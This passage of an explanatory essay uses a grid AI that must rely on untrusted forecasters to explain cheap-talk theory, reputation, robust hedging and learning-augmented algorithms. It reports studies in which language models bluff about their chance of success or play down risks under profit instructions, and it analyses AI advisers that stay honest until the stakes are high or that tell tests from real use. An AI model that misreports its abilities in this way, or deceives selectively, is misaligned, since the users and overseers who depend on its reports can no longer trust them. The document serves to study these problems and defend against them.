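| 100% | 6.3% |

The grid AI should distinguish λ, the probability that a particular forecast is a lie, from its general suspicion of the forecaster, because even a dishonest forecaster tells the truth when the truth suits it. On an ordinary day, there might be a 50% chance that the true risk is 4% and a 5% chance that it is 80%. If the grid AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the forecaster would report an 80% risk as 4%, then λ for a 4% forecast is only about 1%. In a cold snap, when 4% and 80% are equally likely, the same suspicion gives a λ of 9.1%, and the grid AI should buy the reserve.

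A forecaster can also gain by making the receiver spend money. One whose owner sells reserve power might report 36% when its own estimate is 4%. The grid AI should ignore a 36% warning only if it is more than 81% sure that the warning is false, because ignoring a true one costs an extra $260,000 on average. A single false alarm therefore costs little by comparison, but a supplier that raised one on every safe day would wipe out the $30,000 a day that its forecasts could save.

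It helps to know which forecasts would benefit the forecaster's owner. If the owner profits when the grid goes without reserve, a warning from the forecaster goes against the owner's interest, so it deserves more belief than a reassuring forecast of 4%.

### Why costless messages lose detail

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver can't verify it. Suppose a forecaster wants the grid AI to act as if the risk were 12 percentage points higher than it is. If the grid AI believed its reports, the forecaster would add 12 points. If the grid AI learned to subtract 12, the forecaster would add 24. No fixed correction would let the grid AI recover the exact risk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that when an informed sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's, the sender in equilibrium in effect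 reports only the range in which the true value lies.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the ranges for a simple case. The true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the receiver's action and the action that side prefers. Each range must then be longer than the one below it by four times the bias b. With N ranges, the lowest has length

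(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N,

and this must be above zero. For a bias of 12 points, at most two ranges fit, 0–26% and 26–100%. A receiver that hears "low" acts on the midpoint, 13%, and one that hears "high" acts on 63%. A forecaster that believes 26% would like the receiver to act on 38%, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. One that believes 20% would like 32%, which is closer to 13%, so it honestly says "low".

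A bias of one point allows seven ranges, and a bias of 25 points or more allows only one, so the receiver learns nothing from the message. Even a bias well below 25 points can remove enough detail to make the message useless. With a bias of 12 points, even a message of "low" would mean a 13% risk, and the grid AI would still buy the reserve.

Language models don't behave this way by default. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the true value, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked each for a message to the receiver. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. When the bias was one point, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.2 points of that sum. A receiver that has learned the pattern can subtract the bias and recover almost all the information about the true value. At a bias of 12 points, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative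 equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

This is reassuring about the models' habits but not about their abilities. When the prompt revealed how many ranges to use, the reasoning models stated a correct equilibrium range in 20–99% of messages, depending on the model. A supplier could presumably train or prompt a forecaster to be vague in the same way. The grid AI also can't subtract an unknown bias.

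### How a liar earns trust

A dishonest forecaster that expects to be consulted again has a reason to tell the truth most of the time. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point may do better by exploiting that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987) describes the result as an enemy that behaves like a friend to gain better opportunities later.

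Say the supplier earns $1,000 a day from the grid and expects to keep the contract for another 300 days. The contract is worth $300,000, so a lie that was certain to end it would have to earn the owner more than that. But the grid AI can't drop every supplier whose 4% forecast precedes a shortfall, since this happens to honest forecasters too. If it drops the supplier after one in four such misses, reporting an 80% risk as 4% costs the supplier only 0.8 × 0.25 × $300,000 = $60,000 on average. The supplier would then lie only on days when a lie was worth more than $60,000.

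Concern for reputation can also distort an honest forecaster's reports. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) considers an adviser who may share the decision maker's aims or may always push for the same decision. A biased adviser to the grid might always warn of a shortfall because its owner sells reserve. Suppose a shortfall is as likely as not, the adviser has an 80% chance of being honest, and an honest adviser's evidence is right 90% of the time. If neither kind of adviser has future business to protect, only an honest one will give an all-clear, so an all-clear lowers the risk of a shortfall to 10%. A warning raises the risk to only 77%, because the warning might have come from a biased adviser.

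Even when advisers have future business to protect, biased ones warn more often than honest ones, so any warning, even a correct one, lowers the adviser's reputation. An honest adviser that wants its later advice to count may therefore keep quiet about a real danger. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about later decisions, its advice carries no information. The grid AI could promise not to hold past warnings against a supplier, but it would then lose the chance to spot a biased supplier and some of the pressure on that supplier to be honest. Which policy is better depends on the numbers.

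### Why a clean record may not help

A long record is good evidence against a forecaster that lies at random, but it is no evidence against one that waits. Suppose the grid AI gives a 5% chance to the possibility that its forecaster is honest only until the stakes are high, and a 95% chance to its always being honest. Both forecasters would make the same forecasts on 1,000 low-stakes days. Call the probability of the observed record P. Bayes' rule gives

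0.05P / (0.05P + 0.95P) = 0.05,

whatever P is. The suspicion is still 5% after 1,000 good forecasts, and it would still be 5% after a million.

A good record can even raise the probability that the forecaster is competent but not always honest. If the grid AI initially assigned 5% to that possibility, 20% to the forecaster being incompetent, and 75% to it being competent and always honest, a long accurate record would rule out incompetence. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one would then raise the 5% to 6.25%.

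A 5% suspicion that the forecaster is lying changes the decision only on some days. If there is a 5% chance that today's 4% forecast hides an 80% risk, the overall risk is 7.8%. On an ordinary day, that is low enough that the grid AI should still rely on the forecaster's record and go without reserve. But on the kind of day when the forecaster might lie, a shortfall could cost $2,000,000. If the reserve still costs $100,000, the break-even probability is 5%, and the grid AI should buy it.

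Only behaviour on high-stakes days can distinguish the two forecasters. If the forecaster correctly warns of an 80% risk on a day when its owner could have made $50,000 from a lie, the grid AI can rule out a forecaster that would lie for $50,000, but not one that is waiting for $500,000. Starting with small decisions and gradually trusting the forecaster with larger ones has the same limit, though a patient liar must still provide good forecasts in the meantime.

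### Hiding which forecasts matter

If a forecaster can't tell which questions are important, it can't save its lies for them. The grid AI might send 50 questions a day about different regions and dates, with only one question affecting a purchase. A lie worth $100,000 on that question is then worth $2,000 on average, because the forecaster has to guess which one it is. The forecaster could lie on all 50, but the grid AI would soon notice that shortfalls were following too many of the forecaster's low forecasts.

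*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Eric Chen and co-authors to test an AI system without revealing which tasks are real. With enough tests, a misaligned system either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. The result requires that the system have imperfect recall, so that it can't tell from its history whether it is being tested.

A commercial supplier probably doesn't meet that condition. It can store all the questions and later compare them with the grid's purchases, which other companies in the market may be able to see. The important question may also be obvious from news of a cold snap and rising power prices. If the supplier can narrow the 50 questions to two, the average value of a lie goes back up to $50,000. Hiding the stakes is therefore most useful for routine decisions, where the supplier had less to gain from lying anyway.

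### The Confidence Game

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study whether an AI agent would stay honest to protect its reputation. In each of two rounds, a user either does a task herself or delegates it to the agent. If she does it herself, she always succeeds but spends effort worth 0.50. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 0.10 and the agent may fail. A completed task is worth 1.00, so she should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

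The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, and it reports one of these two numbers. Some agents always report the truth. Strategic agents report whichever number earns them more in fees, which they collect even when they fail. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or how able it is, and she learns whether it can do a task only by delegating it.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute a failure after an "85%" report to bad luck, since honest agents fail 15% of such tasks. Bluffing would then not harm the agent's reputation, so the agent would bluff. The same problem arises when a shortfall follows a 4% forecast from the grid AI.

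In the model, more trust also leads to more bluffing. If the agent's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, even if it cares mostly about the next round. With a weaker reputation, a patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks.

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. In the prompt, they gave the model its true chance of success, described it as a strategic agent of high ability, and asked it to maximize its fees over the two rounds. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on each round, the model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was 15%. It reported its chance correctly on 98.3% of the easy tasks, where its true chance was 85%.

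How often tasks rated at 85% succeed then depends on the mix of tasks. High-ability agents get easy tasks 80% of the time. At the measured bluffing rate, about 76% of the tasks they rate at 85% succeed, so the user should still delegate. Low-ability agents get easy tasks only 20% of the time. If they bluffed at the same rate, about 36% of the tasks they rate at 85% would succeed, and the user should do the task herself.

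Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much the user would lose over the two rounds. Under the measured behaviour, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could avoid only 29% of this loss, because the other 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain. If every agent were strategic, a user who took reports at face value would be better off with no agent unless more than 64% of agents were of high ability.

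In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and could report any confidence from 0 to 1. Arghal and colleagues did not tell it its chance of being right, so they compared the confidence it reported in the game with the confidence it reported when simply asked. It was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points when simply asked and by 19.2 in the game. Its reports in the game were also less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 were right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time inside it.

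The prompt gave the model a motive to mislead and stated that a strategic agent's report need not be true, so the 56% doesn't show how often a model would mislead a user unprompted. The figure also comes from only one model, and changing the prompt's wording raised the user's loss to as much as 85%. Still, the prompt never recommended bluffing; the model inferred that bluffing would be to its advantage.

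These results look much worse than those of Hasani Balyani and colleagues, whose models revealed nearly everything despite an incentive not to. The messages available to the models may explain part of the difference. A receiver can correct for a model that adds 12 points to every number, but a model that must report either 85% or 15% can exaggerate only by hiding the truth completely. This can't be the whole explanation, because reports in the mathematics experiment still lost information even though any number was allowed. It is safer for the grid AI to assume that knowing a forecaster's motive won't be enough to recover the forecaster's real estimate.

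### Slanted reports without a plan to deceive

A forecast can be slanted even if nobody intended to mislead. Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested whether ordinary business language affects how models judge risk. Eight models reviewed company documents containing an ambiguous warning sign. In one example, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold. Some prompts added a paragraph that made profitability the model's main objective and told it not to escalate routine matters or miss serious risks.

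Across 3,600 trials, this paragraph made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. They also rated the same problems as less severe and recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, compared with 74.4% without it. The effect was above 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini but close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model.

According to So, the objective changes what the models perceive as well as what they report. The severity ratings don't establish this, because a rating is also a report. In a follow-up with four of the models, an objective that mentioned only safety had almost no effect (0.6 points), which supports the idea that the direction of the objective matters. But "sound business judgment" had nearly as large an effect as profit (7.2 points against 8.3), and so did an objective that combined profit with safety (6.4 points, p =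 0.051). The slant may therefore come from businesslike instructions in general. Because the documents were ambiguous by design, the study can't show which judgments were correct. For the grid AI, this means a supplier's hidden prompt could make a forecaster read an unclear maintenance notice as harmless, even if the supplier never asked for low forecasts.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for slant in models that had no stated objective. They asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail, in 60 situations such as exams and business projects. Their score is

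P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

with both probabilities in percent. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores, −5.1 and −7.7.

The name is misleading because overstating the chance of failure raises the score as much as overstating the chance of success. A model that gave every project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero, however unrealistic those forecasts were. A positive score shows only that the model's two probabilities add up to more than 100%, not that the model is biased towards predicting success. Yuan and colleagues also found this kind of inconsistency.

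Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This training lowered the score in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. A supplier can therefore change the direction of a forecaster's errors without intending to. When a question stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the inconsistency disappeared. Telling a forecaster the 20% base rate would not necessarily fix its forecasts, because the questions in the study contained their own answers, while the grid AI is paying for a number that differs from the base rate.

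The grid AI needs to separate three possible causes of a low forecast because each calls for a different response:

- A bias is an error that is present whatever the forecaster stands to gain. The grid AI can measure it on ordinary days and correct for it, for example by reading "4%" as 12%.
- An incentive effect appears when the forecaster's objective or reward changes. A correction learned on ordinary days may be wrong on profitable ones, so the grid AI should compare days with similar stakes. If the supplier allows it, the grid AI can also ask the same question with and without the business instructions.
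- Intent to deceive means reporting something other than one's own estimate in order to mislead. Outcomes alone rarely reveal it, because the grid AI doesn't know what the forecaster believed.

The first experiment in the Confidence Game comes closest to isolating the last of these, since the model knew the true probability and reported another, though it was playing a role that the prompt had assigned. So's trials had no true probability to compare the forecasts with, so the results show an effect of incentives but don't establish intent. The grid AI can act without settling intent, but it does have to ask whether past errors are a guide to tomorrow's, which they aren't if the forecaster would lie only on days like tomorrow.

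### Limiting what a forecaster can influence

Fudenberg and Liang instead ask how much harm an undetected lie could do. In their model, a decision maker chooses which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The decision maker knows from past data that 40% of patients need treatment, but not which ones.

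The decision maker gives an AI system one more attribute of the patients, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the need for treatment differs between the groups. The AI's report has to fit the known facts, so it can't claim, for example, that everyone needs treatment, because the rates of need in the two groups must average out to 40%.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI says so. The decision maker treats that group and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. But the AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, this lie fits the known facts. The decision maker then treats the larger group, the 60% who don't need treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient in the population.

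The decision maker can reduce this danger by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If it singles out just under 20%, the AI can no longer make the remaining group of just over 80% look worth treating, because at least half of that group, or more than 40% of all patients, would have to need treatment. A lie can then affect only the patients in the small group. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point, although it involves no hedge of the kind that the grid AI buys. The last column of the table weights the best and worst cases by their probabilities.

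| Policy | Share of patients singled out | Best case | Worst case | Best policy if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Hedge point | Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

These thresholds are far higher than the grid AI's 7.9% because a needless treatment does only as much harm as a correct one does good. For the grid, the loss from a successful lie is more than ten times the saving from an honest 4% forecast.

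If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI can never make the larger group look worth treating. The share of patients singled out then caps the harm. When 30% need treatment and the decision maker will accept needless treatment for at most 10%, they should use an attribute that singles out only 10%. But the cap reduces the possible benefit by just as much. A decision maker who cares only about the average result should therefore either trust the AI fully or exclude it. The cap is for those who can't accept a loss above a certain size.

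If the grid AI knows that half of all days carry a 4% risk of a shortfall and half carry 36%, it can reject a forecaster that reports 4% every day. It can't immediately reject one that reports 4% on the dangerous days and 36% on the safe ones. Those forecasts still average 20%, but the grid now buys reserve only on the safe days, and its average cost rises from $70,000 to $230,000 a day. Fudenberg and Liang study a single round of decisions, whereas the grid AI would see within weeks that shortfalls were more common after 4% forecasts than after 36% ones. Their worst case therefore applies to the grid AI mainly on rare and expensive days, when it can't wait for a pattern.

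A cap for the grid would limit the share of days on which a forecast can cancel the reserve. With a cap of 5% of days, an honest forecaster saves at most $3,000 a day on average, and one that hides an 80% risk each time costs an extra $35,000. The grid AI should also choose the eligible days, because a dishonest forecaster would use all of its allowed days on the most dangerous ones. Excluding cold snaps and days with unusually large losses removes the opportunities that a dishonest forecaster would wait for.

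### How hostile a real forecaster is likely to be

Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI knows the truth and wants to do as much harm as possible. They leave partial alignment to future work. How well the assumption fits the grid's supplier depends on what its owner earns money from.

An owner that sells emergency power during shortfalls comes close to the worst case. It profits most when the grid has no reserve on the most dangerous days, which is also the worst outcome for the grid. Its forecaster would therefore want to call dangerous days safe and safe days dangerous. The assumption that the forecaster knows everything matters less. If it still had to call half of the days safe, a forecaster that knew exactly which days would bring a shortfall could raise the grid's average cost only from $230,000 to $250,000 a day.

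Another owner might earn a commission on every day without reserve and not care about shortfalls. If the grid AI knows that exactly half of all days are safe, this owner can't increase the number of 4% forecasts and gains nothing by putting them on the wrong days. Even a small reward for accuracy would then make honest forecasting the owner's best choice, at a cost to the grid of $70,000 a day.

The grid loses that protection if its AI knows only the 20% average. The forecaster could report 9.5% on 88 days out of 100 and 97% on the other 12, which also averages 20%. Even if the forecaster weren't malevolent and put all 12 warnings on dangerous days, the grid would pay about $169,000 a day, more than the $100,000 it would pay to buy reserve every day with no forecaster.

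A grid AI that can find out who owns the supplier can choose its protection to suit the owner. If the owner is a commission, the grid AI can check the forecasts against detailed records of how often each level of risk occurs. If the owner profits from shortfalls, these checks aren't enough, and a second supplier helps only if it has a different owner. If the grid AI can't find out who the owner is, it can still prevent forecasts from canceling the reserve on the most expensive days, which limits the loss whatever the owner wants.

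## Hedging rules that hold up however bad the forecasts are

The earlier calculations needed at least one probability about the forecaster, such as the chance that it is informative or that it is lying. When the supplier is new, the owner is unknown and the day is unusual, the grid AI may have no defensible figure for either. It can still use rules that limit the damage however bad the forecast is.

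### Minimax regret for a single decision

Regret is how much worse a decision turned out than the best decision would have in hindsight. Under the minimax-regret rule, the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose the grid AI buys a share h of the reserve. If a shortfall happens, it pays $100,000h for the reserve and $1,000,000(1 − h) in damage, when full reserve would have cost $100,000. Its regret is $900,000(1 − h). If no shortfall happens, its regret is the $100,000h it spent for nothing. Raising h lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

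900,000(1 − h) = 100,000h, which gives h = 0.9.

The grid AI should buy 90% of the reserve, which makes its regret $90,000 whatever happens. If a full hedge costs C and prevents a loss of L, the share to buy is 1 − C/L and the largest regret is C(1 − C/L).

This is a special case of a formula in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) for dividing patients between two treatments when nobody knows which is better. Splitting the patients makes some mistakes certain but keeps each one small. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows that an all-or-nothing choice has a larger maximum regret. For the grid, buying all of the reserve has a maximum regret of $100,000, which is only modestly larger than that of splitting, while buying none has a maximum regret of $900,000.

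This calculation uses neither the forecast nor the 20% base rate, so the grid AI would buy 90% of the reserve whether the forecaster said 4% or 36%. If it did this every day, it would pay an average of $110,000, made up of $90,000 for the reserve and $20,000 for the uncovered tenth of the losses. Buying full reserve every day would cost $100,000, and acting on the calibrated forecaster would cost $70,000. The rule is therefore a poor choice for repeated decisions when the receiver knows the base rate, but it suits a single decision about which the receiver knows almost nothing.

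A receiver that knows a little more can narrow the range. Suppose the grid AI is confident that the chance of a shortfall lies somewhere between a low value and a high value on either side of the break-even probability, but can't say where. The minimax-regret share is then

h = (high − C/L) / (high − low).

If the risk could be anything from 4% to 20%, the grid AI should buy 62.5% of the reserve, and its choice will cost at most $37,500 more on average than the best one. If the forecaster could be hiding an 80% risk, the grid AI should buy 92%, and the maximum average extra cost rises to about $55,000.

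An awkward feature of the rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change its answer. Suppose the grid AI could also promise tomorrow's power to a neighbouring country, earning $100,000 if there is no shortfall and losing $2,000,000 if there is one. It would never do this, but the option raises the best possible result on a day without a shortfall, and therefore the regret of every other choice that day. The minimax-regret share of the reserve drops from 90% to 80%. Comparing average costs avoids this problem.

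Minimizing maximum regret may also fail to give one answer once the receiver has data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that several decision rules may share the smallest maximum regret when the data can't settle which option is better.

### Renting or buying with an untrusted forecast

Computer scientists have studied how to use a forecast of unknown quality while limiting the harm if it is wrong. Their standard example is the ski rental problem, in which a skier decides each day whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last.

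Suppose the grid needs a backup generator that costs $1,000 a day to rent or $100,000 to buy. If the need will last 100 days or more, the grid AI should buy at once, and otherwise it should rent throughout. Without a forecast, it can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100 if it still needs the generator. It then never pays more than twice the best possible cost, and no rule that uses neither forecasts nor random choices can guarantee a better ratio.

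Now suppose a forecaster predicts that the need will last 30 days. If the grid AI fully trusts the forecast, it rents for as long as the need continues. If the need lasts 1,000 days, it pays $1,000,000 instead of $100,000, and this ratio can grow without limit. Following the forecast only half the time, on a coin toss, doesn't fix this because half of an unlimited loss is still unlimited, as Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*.

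Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a paper first presented in 2018, give a rule that does limit the loss. The receiver chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. (This λ is a setting, unlike the probability of a lie in the previous section.) With b for the purchase price in days of rent, the rule is:

- If the forecast is b days or more, buy at the start of day λb.
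- If the forecast is shorter, buy at the start of day b/λ, if the need lasts that long.

With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the grid AI buys on day 50 after a long forecast and on day 200 after a short one. A forecast can speed up or delay the purchase but can't prevent it.

A hedging rule's consistency is the highest possible ratio of its cost to the best possible cost when the forecast is right. Its robustness is the highest that ratio can be, however wrong the forecast is.

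To find the consistency, suppose the forecast is right. If it is short, the grid AI rents throughout, which is the best choice. If it is long, the grid AI pays for about λb days of rent and then the purchase price, when the best choice would have cost b. The ratio is (b + λb) / b = 1 + λ. In the example it pays $149,000 instead of $100,000, just under 1.5 times as much.

Robustness depends on two bad cases. After a long forecast, the need may end on the day the grid AI buys. It then pays b + λb for something that would have cost λb to rent, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. In the example, it pays $149,000 instead of $50,000. After a short forecast, the need may outlast day b/λ. The grid AI then pays b + b/λ instead of b, again a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. In the example, it pays $299,000 instead of $100,000. Both example ratios are just under 3.

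| λ | Buy after a long forecast | Buy after a short forecast | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Day 10 | Day 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | Day 25 | Day 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Day 50 | Day 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | Day 100 | Day 100 | 2 | 2 |

At λ = 1 the forecast has no effect, and the rule is the ordinary one of buying on day 100.

Kumar and colleagues also give a version that picks the purchase day at random. At λ = 0.5, its consistency is about 1.27 and its robustness about 2.6, both better than before. These are averages over the random choice, and they hold only if whoever controls the forecast can't predict that choice.

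### Why the trade-off is unavoidable

No rule can avoid this trade-off. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof for rules that don't use random choices. Suppose the forecast is for a very long need and the rule has a consistency of 1.5. If the forecast is right, the grid AI may pay at most $150,000, so it has to buy by day 51, before it can tell whether the forecast is right. If the need ends on day 51, the grid AI has paid $150,000 for something worth $51,000, a ratio of 2.94. As the purchase price grows relative to the daily rent, this ratio approaches 3, or 1 + 1/λ in general. The paper also proves a matching limit for rules that use random choices, so the random version above is essentially the best possible too.

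*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) proves a limit of the same kind for a buyer of energy. The proof compares two situations that look identical at first and come with the same advice. To do well where the advice is right, the buyer must buy a lot early, and cannot undo those purchases once the situations differ.

Zhao and colleagues stress that a receiver has to fix λ before it knows the forecast's error. A rule that adjusts λ along the way needs some early sign of that error and a separate proof.

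### Rules that break down after a tiny error

Consistency measures how well a rule performs when the forecast is perfect, and robustness measures how well it performs when the forecast is terrible, but most forecasts are slightly wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) shows that some rules with the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness lose all the benefit of the forecast after a tiny error.

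One example is a seller who sees a series of prices and must accept or refuse each as it comes. Suppose the grid AI has stored power to sell, at prices between $10 and $160 per unit, and the forecaster predicts the day's highest price. One hedging rule guarantees at least half of the highest price if the forecast is right and at least an eighth if it is wrong. Under this rule, when the forecast is $80 or more, the AI refuses any price below $80. If the forecast is $80 and the highest price is $79.99, the AI refuses it and may end up selling for $10, so an error of one cent is enough to cut the guarantee from a half to an eighth.

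To make the rule less sensitive to small errors, Benomar and Perchet lower the minimum price by a random amount. With a moderate setting, the grid AI would pick a minimum between about $49 and $80. The guarantees drop to 39% and 10% on average, but the first now falls gradually as the error grows, so a one-cent error hardly matters. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) cites a 2024 proof by Elenter and colleagues that, for a seller that can sell a little at a time, every rule with the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness is brittle to small errors. Such a seller has to give up some consistency or robustness to be safe against them.

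The rent-or-buy problem is easier, because some rules can handle small errors better than others with the same consistency and robustness. After a short forecast, the grid AI could buy on day 100 instead of day 200 and keep the ratios of 1.5 and 3. Suppose the forecast is 99 days and the need lasts 101. Buying on day 100 costs $199,000, almost twice the best possible cost, while waiting for day 200 costs $101,000. But if the need lasts 300 days, buying on day 100 saves $100,000 compared with waiting. Benomar and Perchet find that buying later handles small errors better, while buying earlier gives better guarantees on average cost.

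### Newer rules that use more information

If the receiver knows roughly how often forecasts are on the right side of 100 days, it can choose λ with a formula from Benomar and Perchet. For a forecaster that is right 90% of the time, the best λ is about 0.28, and the grid AI waits until day 100 to buy after a short forecast. It then pays at most 1.35 times the best possible cost on average. Even a forecaster that is right half the time gives a ratio of 1.81, slightly better than the ordinary rule's 2, because its errors work like a random choice of day.

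Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, use a probability for each case instead of one level of trust for all of them. Their forecaster states the chance v that the need will last more than b days. If v is 80% or less, the grid AI follows the ordinary rule. Above that, it buys after

b × √((1 − v) / v)

days, which is day 33 for a 90% chance and about day 10 for 99%. If the forecaster is calibrated, the expected ratio is never above 1.8, and at 99% it is at most 1.2.

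This rule has no robustness if the receiver assumes perfect calibration, because the receiver would then buy immediately on a stated 100%. Shen and colleagues let the receiver allow for a calibration error. An allowance of five percentage points stops the grid AI from buying before about day 22 and gives a robustness of 5.6. With an allowance of a third or more, the rule ignores the forecast. The allowance serves the same purpose as λ, but the receiver can estimate it from a track record. It helps less against a forecaster that is calibrated on ordinary days and lies on an expensive one, because only the worst-case ratio of 5.6 then applies.

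*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) uses a forecast that gives a probability for every possible length. Such a forecast is useful when a need is likely to last either two days or 200, because any single number would mislead. The rule finds the best day to buy if the forecast is right, then waits another √b days, or 10 days in the example. It buys earlier if the forecast gives very little chance of the need lasting that long. The extra cost is on the order of √b days of rent when the forecast is right, grows in proportion to the error when the error is larger, and levels off at the order of b log b. The receiver doesn't need to know the size of the error. Cui and Dinitz also prove that no rule with the same extra cost under a perfect forecast can have a lower order of worst-case cost.

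In simulations with b = 100 and λ = 0.5, *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) found that rules tailored to each forecast consistently cost less than earlier ones. The simulated errors were random, so the results provide little evidence about how the rules would perform with a hostile forecaster.

### Learning whom to follow over many decisions

When the same decision comes up every day, the receiver can learn which forecaster to follow without assuming that any of them is reliable. The method is called multiplicative weights. Each forecaster starts with a weight of 1. After each day, the grid AI works out the loss it would have had by following each forecaster, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates

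new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss),

where η sets how fast it learns. Each morning it picks a forecaster at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and follows it. For the reserve it can instead buy a share equal to the combined weight of the forecasters whose numbers call for a hedge, which costs the same on average.

The proof follows the sum of the weights over T days with N forecasters. Let A be the grid AI's total expected loss and B the total loss of the best forecaster. The sum starts at N and can't end below e^(−ηB), the best forecaster's own weight. On a day when the grid AI's expected loss is a, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηa + η²/8) of its previous value. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

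A − B ≤ ln N / η + Tη / 8.

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). For 1,000 days and 10 forecasters, this is about 34. This bound holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, including one designed to fool the grid AI. According to *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016), no method can guarantee a meaningfully smaller figure when there are many forecasters and many days.

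The excess of 34 over 1,000 days must be scaled to the size of the losses. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses of any size, and the bound grows in proportion to the largest one. If the largest daily loss is $1,000,000, the bound is $34 million, or $34,000 a day, which is more than the $30,000 a day that the calibrated forecaster can save. The grid AI can get a tighter bound because the forecasters' costs differ by at most $100,000 on safe days. With 200 shortfalls in 1,000 days and η set to match, the same proof gives about $14,000 a day. This is still nearly half of the possible saving, but it is a worst case, and the excess should usually be lower.

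The guarantee is also only as good as the best forecaster in the group, so if all ten are terrible, the grid AI may do terribly too. It should include a dummy forecaster that always forecasts 100%, so that its total cost can't be much higher than the cost of buying reserve every day.

### Ruinous losses and unseen outcomes

Multiplicative weights give little protection against a single disaster. If losses are scaled so that the largest possible one, a $1 billion blackout, counts as 1, an allowance of 34 amounts to $34 billion. The method also adjusts weights using only past losses, so a forecaster that is accurate until it lies on one expensive day will have most of the weight when it lies.

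*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that most guarantees of this type assume the learner can recover from every mistake. It proves that when mistakes can be irreparable, a learner must in general either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner can ask less and less often and still be nearly as safe as the mentor. The grid AI could use a human engineer as its mentor on days unlike any it has seen, provided the engineer can answer in time.

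A low average loss is the wrong target when a single mistake can be catastrophic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each day. With a risk of 0.1% a day, the chance of getting through 1,000 days is only 37%. The paper therefore requires the total excess risk over the whole period, not just the daily average, to shrink towards zero. It also points out that a learner observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was.

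*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) notes that multiplicative weights also relies on seeing, after each round, the loss that every forecaster's advice would have led to. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover hedges that hide the outcome, such as paying factories to cut demand.

### Worst cases against averages

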